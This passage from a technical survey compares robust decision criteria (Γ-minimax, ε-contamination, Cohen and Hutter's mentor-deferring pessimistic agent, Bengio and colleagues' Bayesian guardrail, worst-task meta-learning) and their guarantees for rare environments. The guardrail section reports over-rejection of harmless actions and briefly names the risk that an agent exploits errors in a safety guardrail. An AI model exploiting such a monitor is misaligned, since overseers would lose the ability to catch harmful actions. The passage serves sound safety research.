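A designer who can neither name one prior nor accept every environment as equally relevant can name a set of priors, usually written Γ. The Γ-minimax policy has the smallest possible value of

$$\max_{P\in\Gamma}\ \sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,R(\pi,\theta).$$

This is ordinary Bayesian regret if Γ contains a single prior, and worst-case regret if Γ contains all priors. In *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) consider Markov decision processes where nature chooses the prior from such a set.

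If a policy's average regret is at most V under every prior in Γ, then its regret in an environment θ is at most V divided by the highest probability that any prior in Γ gives θ. A single prior that gives a rare environment substantial probability is therefore enough to tighten the bound for that environment.

The result can depend sharply on where the set Γ ends. In the one-in-a-million example, trying B is worthwhile on average if the rare environment's probability is above about one in 10,000. If Γ includes probabilities from one in a million to one in 100,000, the Γ-minimax policy never tries B and has a regret of 5,000 in the rare environment. If the range extends to one in 100, the policy tries B almost every time, and its regret is at most about 0.5 in either environment.

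A simpler version trusts one prior but allows for a share ε of its probability to be misplaced in any way at all. The criterion then becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{Bayesian regret}+\varepsilon\times\text{worst-case regret}.$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues note that Hodges and Lehmann interpolated between expected and maximal risk in 1952. If the combined value is V, regret in every environment is at most V/ε, however small that environment's prior probability. With ε at 1%, the best policy in the example has a V of about 0.5, so its regret is at most about 50 in either environment. If the class includes a hopeless environment, though, V is large and the guarantee is again weak.

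Finding a minimax policy can take a lot of computation. Kleine Buening and colleagues found minimax policies over all priors by repeatedly solving for the best response to one prior and discarding priors that could not be the worst. They used a horizon of only five steps so that they could compute exact best responses. With 16 possible environments, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best response to a uniform prior. For processes with five states and 1,000 steps, they had to approximate. The resulting policy was the most robust of three policies across six test priors, but they could not guarantee that it was close to minimax.

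### The worst case over plausible environments

The set of environments can also shrink as evidence comes in. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. The agent avoids anything new, so it can hand over single decisions to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. It does this more readily when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero.

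Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let p be the prior probability of the true model. The probability that the agent never causes a given event for the first time, except through an action its mentor chose, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,p}.$$

The constant c comes from the proof, which works as follows:

1. Imagine a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Its prior probability is c times that of the truth.
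2. Until the event happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so their posterior probabilities keep the same ratio.
3. The posterior probability of the truth is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior value, by the martingale argument that Liu and Li also use. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays in the set.
4. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan has a value of zero, asks the mentor.

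This protects against harms that the designers never described, if the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. But the guarantee depends on p. If p is one in a million and c is 0.1, a 99% guarantee requires the set to cover all but a billionth of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter reply that a period of learning from the mentor would raise the probability of the truth before the agent takes over. This works only if the mentor's experience distinguishes the truth from its rivals. For example, a mentor who never looks in a temporary folder provides no evidence about whether it contains backups. The agent is also intractable for all but very simple sets of models, and its performance guarantee puts no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the guaranteed performance.

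*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a guardrail that checks another agent's actions. Averaging the estimates of harm from different theories of the world may hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate from any sufficiently plausible theory. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It rejects an action if any remaining theory puts the chance of harm above a threshold.

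If α is less than δp, the highest estimate never falls below the true chance of harm, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the true theory's prior probability p is one in a million and the designer wants a 99% guarantee, α must be below one in 100 million. In both this method and Cohen and Hutter's, the designer can keep a small p from making harm more likely by choosing a more cautious setting, but has to choose it without knowing p.

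Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a bandit with ten arms that "explodes" if a reward is too high, as when a firm's profits conflict with safety. Ten hidden yes-or-no parameters determined the rewards, giving 1,024 equally likely settings. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α near zero, as this guarantee requires, the guardrail rejected almost every action, even in this small problem. This prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average estimate. Bengio and colleagues list how to control excessive caution as an open problem, along with the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

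Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the risk over a whole run. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities and a 10% threshold allowed many explosions, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### Training for the hardest tasks

A developer can also aim for robustness during training, without computing a posterior. In meta-learning, a model trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) replaces the usual average loss over training tasks with the loss on the worst task. Its algorithm alternates between improving the model and shifting weight towards the tasks where the model currently does badly.

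They tested it on handwritten characters from 25 alphabets. In one version, the model had to tell apart 20 characters from the same alphabet after seeing one example of each. Standard training drew each alphabet in proportion to the number of ways to choose 20 characters from it, so an alphabet of 40 characters would appear about 138 billion times as often as one of 20. The table gives accuracies in percent, including those on 20 alphabets not used in training.

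| Accuracy | Standard training | Training for the worst task |
|---|---|---|
| Training alphabets, weighted by frequency | 99.2 | 92.2 |
| Worst training alphabet | 33.9 | 82.4 |
| New alphabets, average | 67.6 | 74.3 |
| Worst new alphabet | 49.7 | 58.4 |

The model from standard training did very well on average but failed two-thirds of the time on one alphabet. Training for the worst task lowered the average by seven points and raised the score on that alphabet by almost 50. The gains on new alphabets are encouraging, but Collins and colleagues' theorem covers only new tasks that are mixtures of training tasks.

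Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, object that such training focuses on a single extreme case, and that a bad outcome is unavoidable in some tasks. They instead maximise the average return over the worst fraction f of tasks, known in finance as conditional value at risk. This equals the average over all tasks when f is 1 and approaches the worst case as f approaches zero.

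Their criterion, applied to regret, is a special case of Γ-minimax. The average regret over the worst fraction f of tasks equals the highest average regret over all task distributions in which no task is more than 1/f times as likely as in training. A developer who trains on the worst 5% therefore prepares for any deployment with a density ratio C of up to 20. The full guarantee applies to any environment with a prior probability of at least 5%. For an environment with a lower prior probability p, the bound is larger by a factor of 0.05/p, which is 50,000 when p is one in a million.

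The RoML algorithm finds tasks with low returns and trains on them more often. In one test, an agent could either cross a chasm by a short bridge that rain could make slippery or take a longer, safer path. An agent with standard training used the bridge and occasionally fell, while an agent trained for the worst 1% of tasks took the longer path. In all 18 experiments with simulated walking and running robots, RoML improved the average return on the worst 5% of tasks, and in five it also slightly improved the overall average.

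RoML needs a known distribution of tasks and some control over which ones to train on. Greenberg and colleagues also tried learning only from the worst 5% of each batch, a simpler method that failed completely in the experiments with a running cheetah. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023) also warns that training on the worst task may be too conservative when that task is extremely unlikely. Training on tasks with high regret instead of low return, as in the maze study of goal misgeneralization, avoids part of this problem.

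### Guarantees for an environment with prior probability p

In the table, V is the value that the agent achieves on each criterion.

| Criterion | Guarantee for an environment with prior probability p | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regret | Regret of at most V/p | Weak protection in rare environments |
| Worst-case regret | Regret of at most V for any p, if the environment is in the class | Lost reward in likely environments; V may be linear in T |
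| Γ-minimax | Regret of at most V divided by the highest probability that any prior in Γ gives the environment | Choosing Γ and solving the game |
| Average regret over the worst fraction f | Regret of at most V if p ≥ f, otherwise Vf/p | A known task distribution and control over training tasks |
| Loss on the worst training task | Loss of about V or less for any p, if the task is a training task or a mixture of them | Lower average performance |
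| Cohen and Hutter's pessimism | No unprecedented event without the mentor, with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cp) | A mentor and an intractable computation |
| Bengio and colleagues' guardrail | Chance of harm never underestimated, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α < δp | Rejection of many harmless actions |
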